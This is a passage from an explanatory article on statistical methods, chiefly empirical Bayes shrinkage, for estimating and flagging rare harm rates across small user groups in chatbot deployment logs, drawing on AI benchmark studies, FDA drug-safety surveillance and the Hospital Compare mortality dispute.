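Armstrong and colleagues applied the method to estimates of how growing up in each of 595 American areas affects children's later incomes. Over 90% of the areas had weights below 0.3. The robust intervals were still only 12% to 25% as long, on average, as intervals without shrinkage. They also built a version for Poisson counts, which are closer to harm data. With an exponential prior, this version's interval was more than 25% shorter than the usual Poisson interval when groups averaged 0.85 events or fewer, a range that includes groups of 500 conversations, which average 0.4 harms under the invented prior. They described the standard interval's worst-case coverage in that test as "disastrously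 low".

### What average coverage promises to one group

The robust interval guarantees average coverage. If the analyst repeated the data collection many times with the true rates fixed, each group's interval would contain its true rate in some share of the repetitions, and these shares would average at least 95% across all the groups. The guarantee holds exactly only in the limit as the number of groups grows, because the method still has to estimate the variance.

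Average coverage of 95% doesn't guarantee 95% coverage for any particular group. With 100 groups, the average is 95% even if 95 intervals always contain the true rate and the other five never do. The intervals fail for groups whose true rates are far from their targets. For a group like B, coverage of the robust interval drops below 95% once the true rate passes roughly 2.5 per 1,000, about three times the average rate. The group's own data can't reliably show that its true rate is that high.

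Armstrong and colleagues defend guaranteeing coverage only on average across groups. They argue that shrinkage itself allows larger errors for some groups in return for smaller errors on average. They also point out that intervals could not be made much shorter under a stricter guarantee. An interval with 95% coverage for every group separately can be at most 15% shorter, on average, than the usual one without shrinkage.

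An analyst can strengthen the coverage guarantee for chosen traits by including them as covariates. If gender is included, for example, the robust method controls average coverage among women and among men, provided the variation around the targets is similar for both. It still doesn't guarantee coverage for any one small group of women.

Selection is another problem, because a safety team will probably look first at the groups with the highest direct estimates, and average coverage over all groups is a poor guide to coverage among those few. Armstrong and colleagues derive a wider interval for groups selected in this way. Fogliato and colleagues found average coverage of at least 90% in most cases when they ran tests on AI benchmarks, but they averaged over all the groups.

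### How far apart the groups are

A company may also want one number for how much harm rates differ between groups. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examines six such measures, including the gap between the best and worst groups, their ratio and the variance across groups. All six overstate the differences when calculated from direct estimates. For the variance, the average excess equals the groups' average sampling variance, which the method of moments subtracts.

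Measures of inequality overstate the variation between groups more when the groups are small, so they can mislead a company about which trait matters. If a company divides the same users into 15 age bands and 40 languages, the language groups will be smaller on average. Harm rates may then appear more unequal across languages than across age bands, even if the true variation is the same.

Subtracting the excess gives a good estimate of the variance but not a good interval for it. Analysts often calculate such intervals by bootstrapping, which means resampling each group's data many times and recalculating the variance each time. Resampling adds chance variation to what was already in the data, so Lum and colleagues subtract roughly twice as much from each resampled figure. They simulated 100 groups of 50 people, with a model that was equally accurate across groups. Bootstrap intervals with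 no correction or a single correction never contained the true variance of zero, while those with the double correction contained it 99.7% of the time.

The correction also changed the conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on 1994 US census records to predict who earned over $50,000. Uncorrected intervals indicated that the model's success at identifying high earners varied by race and by age, but the doubly corrected intervals included zero variation. Some groups were tiny, so this does not prove equal treatment. Rare harms create another problem for the bootstrap, because resampling Group A's 500 harm-free conversations can never produce a harm. The bootstrap therefore shows no uncertainty about A's rate of zero.

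Shrinkage estimates understate how much harm rates vary between groups, whereas direct estimates overstate it. For groups of 500 conversations under the invented prior, the standard deviation of the true rates is 0.57 per 1,000, compared with 1.39 for the direct estimates and 0.23 for the shrinkage estimates. Someone who judged inequality between groups by the shrinkage estimates would therefore underestimate it by more than half.

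Constrained Bayes estimates, which Louis proposed in 1984, correct this. As *Empirical and Constrained Empirical Bayes Variance Estimation* (2019) explains, they minimise the expected squared error subject to the condition that the estimates vary as much as the true values should. In practice, the analyst multiplies each shrinkage estimate's distance from the overall mean by

√(1 + average posterior variance/variance of the shrinkage estimates)

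For the groups of 500, this is √(1 + 0.267/0.053), or about 2.4, and B's estimate rises from 1.33 to 2.11. Matching the spread makes the estimates less accurate. The typical error for such groups is 0.62 per 1,000, compared with 0.52 for shrinkage and 0.57 for giving every group the pooled rate.

Even the right spread can give the wrong count of high-rate groups. The table returns to the invented example of 100 groups of 500 conversations, with estimates per 1,000:

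| Harms recorded | Groups | Direct | Shrinkage | Constrained Bayes | Probability of exceeding 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 23 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.29 | 6.2% |
| 2 | 6 | 4.00 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 15% |
| 3 | 2 | 6.00 | 1.67 | 2.92 | 29% |

The direct and constrained estimates both put eight groups above 2 per 1,000, and the shrinkage estimates put none there. The exceedance probabilities add up to 4.1, which is the expected number of groups above that rate. Nearly two thirds of that total comes from groups with no recorded harms or only one, so most of the high-rate groups are probably among them.

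### Which groups are worst off

Ranking groups is harder still when their sizes differ. Gelman and Price (1999), in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*, simulated kidney cancer rates for 3,082 US counties, using a gamma-Poisson model in which a county's true rate did not depend on its population. The average county had 80,000 people. The 10% of counties with the highest observed rates averaged only 16,000, because chance produces extreme rates in small populations. The 10% with the highest shrinkage estimates averaged 190,000, because small counties rarely have enough data to move their estimates far from the mean.

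The simulation used the correct model, so a better fit would not have removed the pattern. In deployment logs, a list of the highest direct rates will mostly contain small groups, while a list of the highest shrinkage estimates will tend to omit them. Gelman and Price add that regression on covariates can reduce the problem but doesn't generally eliminate it.

Exceedance probabilities don't give a neutral ranking either, because the order depends on the threshold. Group B has a 15% chance of exceeding 2 harms per 1,000 conversations, while Group C, with 60 harms in 50,000 conversations, has almost no chance. But C has an 89% chance of exceeding 1 per 1,000, compared with 65% for B. A team should therefore choose the threshold for its practical meaning before looking at the results. *Loss Function Based Ranking in Two-Stage, Hierarchical Models* (Lin, Louis and colleagues, 2006) treats ranking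 units and finding those above a threshold as separate goals.

Gelman and Price propose drawing one rate for each county from its posterior, highlighting the highest 10%, and repeating this to produce several maps. If the model is correct, a county's size then has no effect on how often it is highlighted. A county with no data would be highlighted on one map in ten. They concede that most audiences would find conflicting maps confusing, and say they know of no satisfactory solution for general use.

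A company that wants to publish one number per group could use triple-goal estimates. Shen and Louis (1998), in *Triple-goal estimates in two-stage hierarchical models*, designed them to give good individual values, a good overall distribution and good ranks, though no set of estimates can be best at all three. *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (2026) gives a current recipe:

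1. Draw 5,000 plausible values for each group from its posterior.
2. Pool all the draws and take as many evenly spaced quantiles as there are groups.
3. Calculate each group's average rank across the draws.
4. Give the highest quantile to the group with the highest average rank, the next highest to the next group, and so on.

Step 4 is hard to apply when harms are rare. In the table above, the method would put four groups above 2 per 1,000, which is about right. It would pick the two groups with three harms, but would have to choose the other two from six groups with identical records of two harms each. Real groups differ in size and covariates, so exact ties are less common, but the order of groups with similar records would still mean little. The thesis *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) warns that triple-goal estimates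 also depend heavily on the quality of the prior.

Paddock, Ridgeway and colleagues (2006), in *Flexible Distributions for Triple-Goal Estimates in Two-Stage Hierarchical Models*, argue that a single estimate that does well on all three goals makes results more credible and easier to communicate. That is a reasonable argument for a public report, but a safety team can handle several columns of estimates, so using the best figure for each question seems better there.

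### When to raise an alarm

Deciding whether to investigate a group requires a judgment about the consequences of each choice as well as an estimate. Analysts have used empirical Bayes for such decisions for decades. Morris describes how Hoadley, at Bell Labs in 1981, used failure counts to calculate the probability that a system was out of control.

Suppose a company wants to investigate any group with a true rate above 2 per 1,000. Let p be the probability that a group's rate is that high, F the cost of a false alarm, and M the extra cost of missing a harmed group instead of investigating it. Raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and staying silent has an expected cost of pM. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

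p > F/(F + M)

If a false alarm costs $10,000 in staff time and a missed group costs $90,000, the company should act whenever the probability that a group's rate exceeds 2 per 1,000 is above 10%. Group B, at 15%, qualifies even though its rate is probably below that level. A 50% threshold would make sense only if the two mistakes cost the same, and a 95% threshold would treat a false alarm as 19 times worse than a missed group.

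The 10% rule selects eight of the 100 groups in the table, those with two or three harms. On average, about 1.5 of these eight have rates above 2 per 1,000, and the rule misses another 2.6 such groups, more than it finds. It still has the lowest expected cost, about $301,000, compared with $369,000 for investigating no groups and $959,000 for investigating all of them. Investigating a group with one harm in 500 conversations would be justified only if missing a high-rate group cost at least 15 times as much as a false alarm. For a group with no harms, a miss would have to cost at least 57 times as much.

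Whether to raise an alarm also depends on b. At b = 10,000, B's probability is 0.3%, far too low for an alarm, while at b = 1,000 it is 38%, well above the cutoff. The expected costs depend only on the probability averaged over the values of b, so the company doesn't have to decide which b is right. With the weights used earlier, that average is 17%, so the company should investigate.

Assigning a fixed loss to each missed group is a simplification. If the loss instead grows with the number of harms, the shrinkage estimate is the right figure. At 1.33 per 1,000, B's next 10,000 conversations would contain about 13 harms. A safeguard that costs $10,000 and prevents half of them is worthwhile if each harm costs more than about $1,500. But large groups will nearly always get safeguards first under this approach, because the same safeguard prevents more harms where there are more conversations.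 A company that wants to protect small groups as well has to give some weight to the rate itself.

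## How much accuracy shrinkage gains in tests

Testing an estimator requires known true rates, so researchers usually start with a data set large enough to give a reliable rate for each group and treat that rate as the truth. They then draw a small sample, use each method to estimate every group's rate from the sample alone, and measure how far the estimates are from the truth. They repeat this with many samples and average the errors for each method.

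Four studies have tested shrinkage estimators on AI systems. The newest systems are language models from 2024, but an old model's errors are as useful as a new one's for testing an estimator. A bigger limitation is that the studies deal mainly with common outcomes, such as wrong answers. The evidence on rare events comes from drug safety.

### Gains over direct estimates

Fogliato and colleagues ran the largest test. They estimated four language models' accuracy on particular topics, using a dozen multiple-choice benchmarks with between 40 and more than 200 groups of questions each. They drew 1,000 samples from each benchmark, and a group could have as few as ten questions in a sample. On average, empirical Bayes had a mean squared error about 30% lower than the direct estimates and 20% lower than a regression used alone.

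In a second experiment, every group had the same number of questions. The table gives each method's mean squared error as a fraction of the direct estimate's, taking the median across benchmarks:

| Questions per group | Regression alone | Empirical Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 |

With 50 questions per group, the regression's bias made it much less accurate than the direct estimates, but empirical Bayes remained the most accurate of the three because it gave the regression less weight.

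A gain of about a fifth with ten questions is modest. If the analyst knew the prior exactly, the fraction in the last column would equal the weight on a group's own data. A fraction of 0.81 therefore suggests that accuracy varied a great deal between topics, so even ten questions on a topic were more informative than all the questions on other topics. The gain was much larger in an experiment on image captions, probably because the groups of images differed little. Empirical Bayes cut the mean squared error by 80% in that experiment, and the regression alone cut it by 70%.

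The demographic groups in hospital data are more like those in deployment logs. Herlihy and colleagues used 73,988 hospital admissions of people with diabetes to study a program that predicts which patients will return within 30 days. They drew 20 samples of 5,000 admissions and divided each into 32 groups by race, age and gender. Nearly half of the groups had fewer than 25 admissions, and one, Hispanic women over 80, had six. The team estimated six measures of the program's performance for each group, including accuracy and the share of returning patients it missed.

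In this test, empirical Bayes, a James-Stein estimator and the lasso were all much more accurate than the direct estimates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The three methods differed little, though the lasso tended to do best for small groups and empirical Bayes was slightly better for large ones.

The gains can be larger when an analyst also has data from elsewhere. Khodak and colleagues trained a program on census data from California to predict who earns more than $50,000, then estimated its error rate for groups defined by race, sex and age in 50 other US states and territories. They gave each estimator a tenth of the data. The version of SureMap that also uses data from the other states roughly halved the average absolute error in a typical state, compared with direct estimates. If all errors halve, the mean squared error falls by three quarters. In a test with speech recognition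 data split into 20 parts, the error fell by a factor of 2 to 3.5 in every part. Adding data from even one other source was enough to beat every method that used a single source.

### What the gains depend on

These results give mixed support to the idea that an analyst should borrow from the most similar groups. Fogliato and colleagues removed one kind of covariate at a time from their regression. The estimates were least accurate without the indicators for which language model was answering and the model's confidence in its answers. Removing the topic covariates made little difference. For a given language model, the regression predicted nearly the same accuracy for every topic, so most of the gain came from shrinking towards that model's average rather than from borrowing from similar topics.

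Demographic traits were more useful in the census test. When Khodak and colleagues added separate effects for race, sex and age to a version of SureMap that only shrank towards the overall rate, the estimates improved substantially. Adding effects for pairs of traits, such as race and age together, made the estimates slightly worse when the method used one state's data and made no difference when it used all the states. This suggests that groups that share a trait have similar error rates, but the data were too sparse to estimate more complicated patterns.

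A regression that leaves out a real pattern can give worse estimates than using each group's data alone. Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, tested a method that fits a regression to an AI system's risk scores and then calculates the system's performance in each group from the fitted scores. They simulated five million people with the demographic profile of the United States and drew samples of up to 10,000. One measure was the chance that the system ranks a random high-risk person above a random low-risk one. In some simulations, the effect of age on the scores depended on race. A regression without that interaction then had much larger errors on this measure than the direct estimates, and its estimates were poor even for some of the larger groups. In simulations without interactions, a regression that included every interaction did worse than the simple one.

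Shrinkage was also less accurate than direct estimates in a few tests on real data. On the BIG-bench questions that required a written answer, empirical Bayes had a 60% higher mean squared error than the direct estimates, though the typical error rose only from about 3 percentage points to 4. The regression alone had nearly 20 times the direct estimates' mean squared error, so empirical Bayes avoided most, but not all, of the error from shrinking towards a bad target. In the census test, SureMap was less accurate than the direct estimates in two of the 50 states and territories. A simpler James-Stein method, which shrank each group towards the average for the same group elsewhere, usually improved accuracy by less, but it did so in all 50.

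The gain from shrinkage also depends on the number of groups. In two of the eight tabular data sets that Fogliato and colleagues used, the regression alone beat empirical Bayes. Both had fewer than ten groups, probably too few to estimate the regression and how much the groups vary around it.

All these comparisons average errors over many groups, so they can hide large errors for a few. Fogliato and colleagues warn that an analyst who cares about only some of the groups should not aim for the lowest average error over all of them.

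### Whether the intervals were honest

In the benchmark tests, empirical Bayes intervals were about 20% narrower than intervals from direct estimates. Their average coverage was usually at least 90%, slightly below the intended 95% that the direct intervals reached. In the hospital data, the lasso's intervals were also up to 20% narrower, and their coverage was close to the intended level.

The method of Miller and colleagues did less well. In their own tests on simulated people and hospital data, its intervals for small groups were always narrower than the direct ones, and they reported slight overconfidence. When Herlihy and colleagues applied it to the same hospital records with a different prediction program, coverage was well below the intended level and the estimates were less accurate than those from empirical Bayes. Herlihy and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method,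 but both teams found it overconfident, so its narrow intervals may reflect the model's assumptions more than the information in the data.

Treating dependent observations as independent causes a similar problem. Herlihy and colleagues also studied speech recognition errors in 4,282 audio clips from only 105 speakers. When they treated the clips as independent, they found strong evidence that race and gender interact, with p-values below 0.001. When they averaged each speaker's clips, the evidence for an interaction disappeared, although race and gender still had separate effects.

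### The gap between common errors and rare harms

If a model answers 70% of benchmark questions correctly, ten questions yield three errors on average. At 0.8 harms per 1,000 conversations, 500 conversations yield 0.4 harms on average, and a group would need 3,750 conversations to yield three. The benchmark tests therefore provide little evidence of how the estimators behave when most groups have recorded no harms.

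Most of the estimators in these tests assume that direct estimates are roughly normal, which is badly wrong at such low counts. A group of 500 conversations with a true rate of 0.8 per 1,000 has a 67% chance of recording no harms. When that happens, the usual normal 95% interval runs from zero to zero, so it contains the true rate at most a third of the time. The variance formula that Fogliato and colleagues used also has the problem with zero counts described earlier. Herlihy and colleagues avoid this problem, as do Khodak and colleagues, by using one variance figure for all groups, adjusted for group size. In the hospital data, this shared figure also gave the direct intervals the right coverage, while intervals based on each group's own variance were much too narrow.

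Direct estimates are also too weak a baseline when harms are rare. For groups of 500 conversations in the invented example, the pooled estimate was nearly as accurate as shrinkage. A convincing test should therefore show that shrinkage is more accurate than pooling. Herlihy and colleagues did not test the pooled estimate, which might have done as well as shrinkage on the three of their six measures where they could detect no variation between groups. Khodak and colleagues did test it, and in one of their speech recognition tests it was the most accurate method when data were extremely scarce, though it lost that advantage with only modestly more data.

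Of the four studies, the simulations by Miller and colleagues come closest to testing a rare outcome, with a false-positive rate of 1%. At least one version of their method estimated this rate more accurately than direct estimates in each of six simulated settings. But their method uses every person's risk score, including scores far below the cutoff, whereas a harm count uses only the conversations above it. A safety team whose classifier produces a continuous severity score could try the same approach. The accuracy of the estimate would then depend on how well the assumed distribution fits the highest scores, and ordinary conversations provide little evidence about that.

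A group's true harm rate is also hard to establish when the harm is rare. Such a test could use only groups with tens of thousands of conversations, with most of their data hidden to simulate small groups. If users in small groups differ from those in large ones, for instance because they speak a language the model handles badly, the test could make shrinkage look more accurate than it is. The existing tests have a milder form of this bias, since Khodak and colleagues left out groups with fewer than 40 records when they measured accuracy.

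### The drug-safety shrinker

Drug regulators have applied empirical Bayes to sparse counts for more than two decades. The statistician William DuMouchel introduced the gamma-Poisson shrinker in *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999) to search a US database of suspected side effects. The data form a table with one cell for each combination of drug and side effect, and most of its millions of cells contain a count of zero or one.

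For each cell, the method compares the observed number of reports with an expected number E. The observed count follows a Poisson distribution with mean λE, where λ is the true ratio of observed to expected, so E has the same role as the number of conversations in a harm rate. The prior for λ is the mixture of two gamma distributions described earlier. Banks, Woo and colleagues (2005), in *Comparing data mining methods on the VAERS database*, explain that one is concentrated near 1 and represents coincidences, and the other is more spread out and represents real side effects.

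The method summarises the posterior for λ with two scores:

- The empirical Bayes geometric mean, or EBGM, is 2 raised to the posterior average of log₂ λ. It is lower than the ordinary mean because a long upper tail affects it less.
- EB05 is the 5th percentile of the posterior, so there is a 95% probability that λ is higher.

For example, Group B has two harms in 500 conversations, so its direct estimate is five times the average of 0.8 per 1,000. With the single gamma prior used earlier, its EBGM is 1.46 and its EB05 is 0.57.

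According to a white paper by the FDA, the US drug regulator, several of its centres use the shrinker for routine surveillance. Its drug database held more than seven million reports in 2014. A single report of a very unusual combination can produce a ratio of observed to expected of 10,000, which the shrinker reduces to an EBGM close to 1. In the FDA's data, the ratio had to be about 10,000 for the EBGM to exceed 5 with two reports, about 100 with ten reports, and about 10 with twenty. The first vaccine problem that the agency detected with the shrinker alone was fever-related seizures in young children who received the flu vaccine Fluzone in 2010–11.

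The FDA usually counts a combination as a signal, meaning it may deserve investigation, when its EB05 is at least 2. This threshold is very strict for a small group. Under the invented prior, a group of 500 conversations would need eight harms to reach it, which is a direct estimate 20 times the average. The rule in the previous section would investigate after two harms, because it weights a missed group nine times as heavily as a false alarm. An agency that screens a huge number of combinations has good reason to limit false alarms, but a safety team with a hundred groups should not copy its threshold.

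### Side-effect reports and deployment logs

Drug companies have to report suspected side effects, while doctors and patients do so voluntarily. The database does not record how many people took each drug, so the expected count has to come from the reports themselves. It equals the total for the drug multiplied by the total for the side effect, divided by the total for the whole database. If seizures make up 1% of all reported events and a drug has 800 events, the expected number of seizures is eight.

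The resulting ratio compares shares of reports, not risks. A drug that doubled the risk of every side effect could still have ratios close to 1, because each one would remain the same share of the drug's reports. Banks and colleagues add that media coverage can prompt a burst of reports, and that people report serious events more often than mild ones.

Deployment logs record the number of conversations, so an analyst can calculate E as the overall harm rate multiplied by a group's number of conversations. The ratio then compares the group's harm rate with the overall rate. Logs also contain harms that no user complained about, although a classifier may miss them. A company that counted only user complaints would have some of the same problems as a drug regulator, even if it knew how many users it had.

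The closest medical equivalent to logs comes from Brown, Petronis and colleagues (2013), in *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data*. They applied the shrinker to the records of about 3.4 million members of nine US health plans, which show when each person was taking a drug. They based each expected count on the rate of new diagnoses during days without the drug, adjusted for age, sex and health plan. The table shows some results for two diabetes drugs, both of which carry official warnings about heart failure:

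| Diagnosis | Drug | Cases | Expected cases | Unshrunken ratio | EBGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | Rosiglitazone | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Nonhypertensive heart failure | Rosiglitazone | 1 | Under 0.05 | 26.4 | 2.1 |
| Nonhypertensive heart failure | Pioglitazone | 4 | 0.1 | 54.6 | 14.1 |
| Heart failure | Pioglitazone | 5 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Congestive heart failure | Pioglitazone | 35 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

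The last two rows have almost the same unshrunken ratio, but shrinkage more than halves the one based on five cases and barely changes the one based on 35. The mixture's advantage shows in the third row, where four cases were enough for a high score and a signal at the FDA's threshold, because the more spread-out gamma fits such an extreme ratio much better than the gamma for coincidences does.

The first row shows a drawback of shrinkage, because the EBGM implies a risk 40% higher than expected even with no cases. Brown and colleagues found an average ratio of about 1.5 across all diagnoses, not 1, probably because people who take these drugs are sicker than people who don't. Shrinkage pulls estimates from sparse counts towards that average whether or not the drug causes the excess. False alarms would have the same effect in deployment logs.

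### How well the shrinker detects real effects

Comparisons with unshrunken measures show that shrinkage changes which combinations rank highest, but they don't measure how much more accurate the new ranking is. Banks and colleagues compared the two shrinkage scores with two versions of an unshrunken ratio on about 150,000 vaccine reports. Of 69,230 possible combinations of vaccine and event, 14,800 appeared in the reports, about a third of them only once. The basic unshrunken ratio divides an event's share of reports for one vaccine by its share for all other vaccines. This ratio was infinite for 175 combinations because no report for any other vaccine mentioned the event.

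The highest-scoring combinations varied substantially between the four methods, and some known side effects were missing from at least one method's top 100. Banks and colleagues did not choose a best method because, they argued, too few side effects have been confirmed or ruled out to calculate how often each method raises true and false alarms.

Brown and colleagues compared the shrinker with a scan statistic, a method that searches groups of related diagnoses for an excess of cases and corrects for the number of comparisons. The scan statistic produced 71 signals for four drugs. The shrinker produced 48, all among those 71. Its signals included heart failure for the two diabetes drugs and liver disease for terbinafine, an antifungal drug with a known liver risk. Others, such as eye disorders in people taking a diabetes drug, probably came from the disease being treated. The researchers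 did not formally check the signals, so the overlap shows only that the two methods agree. The five strong scan signals that the shrinker left out had many cases but ratios of only 1.4 to 1.9. A safety team that looked only for high ratios could likewise miss a moderately raised harm rate in a large group.

The shrinker is still in use, but it may no longer be the best method. *Two decades of prescription opioid-related cardiovascular safety signals*, a 2026 analysis of FDA reports, uses EB05 as its main measure and describes the EBGM as the most conservative of the popular methods. *Advances in Ontology-Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025) tested a model that allows for an excess of zero counts and borrows information between biologically similar side effects. The model consistently outperformed the shrinker in simulations and on reports from the Veneto region of Italy. This suggests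 that borrowing from similar cells may help when counts are sparse, but the model borrowed between side effects, not between groups of people.

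## Whether similar groups share the same harm process

When a group has 500 conversations and two recorded harms, data from other groups gets five sixths of the weight in its estimate. The tests in the previous section suggest that using other groups' data this way usually helps with common errors, such as wrong answers. But the accuracy of a small group's estimate for a rare harm depends mostly on whether groups with the same recorded traits also have similar rates of that harm, which those tests can't show.

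### Exchangeability

Borrowing information across groups assumes that the groups are exchangeable given their covariates, meaning that nothing else known in advance suggests that one group's true rate is higher or lower than another's. In the Poisson regression, for example, an analyst who had not seen any harm counts would have no reason to expect a higher random effect for one group than for another.

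Groups can be exchangeable even if their true harm rates differ widely, as long as the analyst can't tell beforehand which groups will have the high rates. Exchangeability therefore depends on what the analyst knows. An analyst who knows only age and language could reasonably treat two groups of Spanish-speaking teenagers as exchangeable, but not after learning that one group had reached the chatbot through a charity for runaways.

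An unnoticed difference between groups causes the same problem. The estimates may still be accurate on average across groups with similar covariates, but the estimate for a group with an unusually high harm rate will be too low, and the error can't be detected from that group's covariates.

### Four steps to a recorded harm

For a harm to appear in the counts, a user has to raise a risky subject, the model has to answer badly, the answer has to harm the user, and the classifier has to detect the harm. Multiplying the rates for the four steps gives the recorded harm rate. The three invented groups below have the same age band, language and mix of topics:

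| | Typical group | Group D | Group E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that raise a risky subject | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Share of those that the model answers badly | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Share of bad answers that harm the user | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Share of harms that the classifier detects | 80% | 90% | 40% |
| Harms per 1,000 conversations | 1.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Recorded harms per 1,000 conversations | 0.8 | 4.1 | 0.8 |

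Group D's figures are at most twice the typical group's at every step, but its recorded rate is five times as high. Group E has the typical recorded rate and twice the typical amount of harm. With more data, an analyst would eventually detect that Group D differs from the typical group, but not that Group E does.

Groups with matching covariates can still differ at each step of the harm process. Two groups might both have 30% of their conversations about relationships, but one might ask mostly about dating and the other about violent partners. The model may make more errors with slang from one Spanish-speaking country than from another. One group may contain more people who have nobody else to ask. Classifiers also miss more harm in some dialects than in others, as the tests on African American and Jamaican English showed.

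### Evidence on what users ask and how vulnerable they are

In the youth logs that Maheux and colleagues analysed, chatbot use differed considerably by age. Among 16- and 17-year-olds, 80% of app-days involved using the chatbot as a tool, for instance for homework. Violence appeared in 6% to 8% of their app-days, and sexual and romantic role-play each appeared in 2% to 8%. Among the 429 users recorded as younger than 12, about half of app-days involved tool use, 15% to 24% involved violence, 11% to 19% involved sexual role-play and 6% to 14% involved romantic role-play.

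An analyst who put everyone under 18 in one age band would therefore pull the youngest users' estimates towards those of much older teenagers, who use chatbots differently. That is a good reason to use narrow age bands. Two groups of the same age could also differ, though the differences between ages don't show that they do. In the logs, children used apps marketed for companionship largely for role-play and violence, and general-purpose apps mostly as tools. Two groups of 12-year-olds who prefer different apps could have very different conversations. The choice of app may also explain part of the difference between ages.

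The logs contain only what the children typed. Maheux and colleagues suggest that some of the violent messages may be reactions to chatbots that started or escalated the violence. If so, the first two steps of the harm process are hard to separate. Some of the ages are also doubtful. Parents supplied the birth years, eight users appear as one-year-olds, and an older relative may have been using a young child's device.

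In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) studied vulnerability by asking GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro health and finance questions that contained no personal details. Professionals in the two fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. Another language model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without a profile and once for a particular client.

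Without a profile, the answers scored about 5 (safe). The same answers scored about 3 (somewhat unsafe) for highly vulnerable clients. For clients with medium vulnerability, scores fell by about a point on health and hardly changed on finance. For clients with low vulnerability, scores stayed at 5 or rose towards 6.

The researchers then added up to five facts about the client to each question. They tested the facts users said they would be most likely to mention and, separately, the facts professionals considered most relevant to safety. Neither set eliminated the gap, so the models did not fully adapt their answers even when they had relevant information.

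Kempermann and colleagues call their study exploratory. They did not validate the ratings against human ones, and a language model that reads about a client's debts and illnesses may lower its score more or less automatically. But the direction of the result is plausible, and it matters for deployment logs. A classifier that reads only the conversation, like the rater without a profile, would give the same grade to an answer that was harmless for one user and dangerous for another. Group E could arise in this way, and shrinkage can't correct for it.

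Traits may also combine in ways that their separate effects don't predict. *Why AI Harms Can't Be Fixed One Identity at a Time* (Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) used a language model to analyse 5,300 reports on 1,200 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. It identified 1,513 harmed subjects and found that harm was up to three times as great for some groups defined by a combination of traits, including adolescent girls.

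In the earlier example, the separate effects of age and language gave Group B a predicted rate of 2.4 harms per 1,000 conversations. If the combination tripled the risk, the true rate would be 7.2, but with 500 conversations B's estimate would average only 3.2. It is hard to say how often combinations add risk like this, because incident reports reflect what journalists and others choose to write about and don't record how many people in each group used the systems. In the census test of SureMap, adding effects for pairs of traits did not improve the estimates, but that test covered common errors, and its average over many groups could hide very inaccurate estimates for a few combinations.

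### A group that the prior does not expect

Suppose a group has a true rate of 4 harms per 1,000 conversations, close to Group D's, and that the labels are correct. Under the invented prior, with a = 2 and b = 2,500, the probability of a rate that high is

e^(−10) × (1 + 10) = 0.0005

or about one group in 2,000. With 500 conversations, the group will record two harms on average, and its estimate will average (2 + 2)/3,000, or 1.33 per 1,000. If it records exactly two, its 95% interval ends at 2.9. The interval reaches 4 only if the group records at least five harms, which happens about 5% of the time. An interval that should contain the true rate 95% of the time therefore misses it 95% of the time for this group.

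It may seem that the group would be better off with its direct estimate. The table gives the typical error of each estimate, all in harms per 1,000 conversations:

| Conversations | Average shrinkage estimate | Error of direct estimate | Error of shrinkage estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.33 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 1,500 | 2.00 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 5,000 | 2.93 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

At 500 conversations, the direct estimate is no more accurate than the shrunken one, even for a group whose harm rate is far from what the prior predicts. The two are equally accurate at about 570 conversations, and at 1,500 the direct estimate is clearly better. Shrinkage therefore reduces accuracy most for unusual groups of middling size, whose own data could have shown that something was wrong.

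The direct estimate is too high in some samples and too low in others, but with 500 conversations the shrinkage estimate is almost always too low, because the group would need ten recorded harms for it to reach 4. This bias matters more to a safety team that fears missing an endangered group than the similar error figures suggest. Such a team would do better to use the alarm rule from the earlier example and investigate after two harms, which would catch this group about 59% of the time.

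If several groups had such high rates, the fitted prior would change, but their estimates would still be far too low. Suppose five groups in 100 have a true rate of 4 per 1,000 and the rest follow the invented prior. The method of moments would then raise the prior mean to about 0.96 per 1,000 and lower b to about 1,200. The five groups' estimates would average 1.85 per 1,000, less than half the true rate.

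An analyst can't detect this error in one small group, but can by adding up the results for many. Forty groups with 500 conversations each and a rate of 4 harms per 1,000 conversations would record about 80 harms. With the original prior, their estimates would add up to only about 27. A discrepancy of this kind started a long dispute about the safety of American hospitals.

### The Hospital Compare dispute

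Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, ran a website called Hospital Compare that reported how many heart attack patients died within 30 days at each hospital. About 15% died nationally. Its statistical model was a logistic regression with a random effect:

log-odds of death = hospital effect + (terms for the patient's age and illnesses)

The model used one normal distribution for all hospital effects, regardless of hospital size, so it shrank small hospitals' effects most strongly towards the national mean.

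Earlier research generally found that patients were more likely to die at hospitals that treated few cases like theirs. Ross, Normand and colleagues (2010), in *Hospital Volume and 30-Day Mortality for Three Common Medical Conditions*, confirmed this for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia in more than three million hospital stays. Sharon-Lise Normand also co-wrote the 2006 paper that proposed Medicare's model.

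Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) examined the records of 208,157 heart attack patients at 3,629 hospitals and found that the model underestimated deaths at small hospitals. Adding the number of patients each hospital treats to the model improved its predictions. Glance (2020), in *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings*, calls the underestimate striking.

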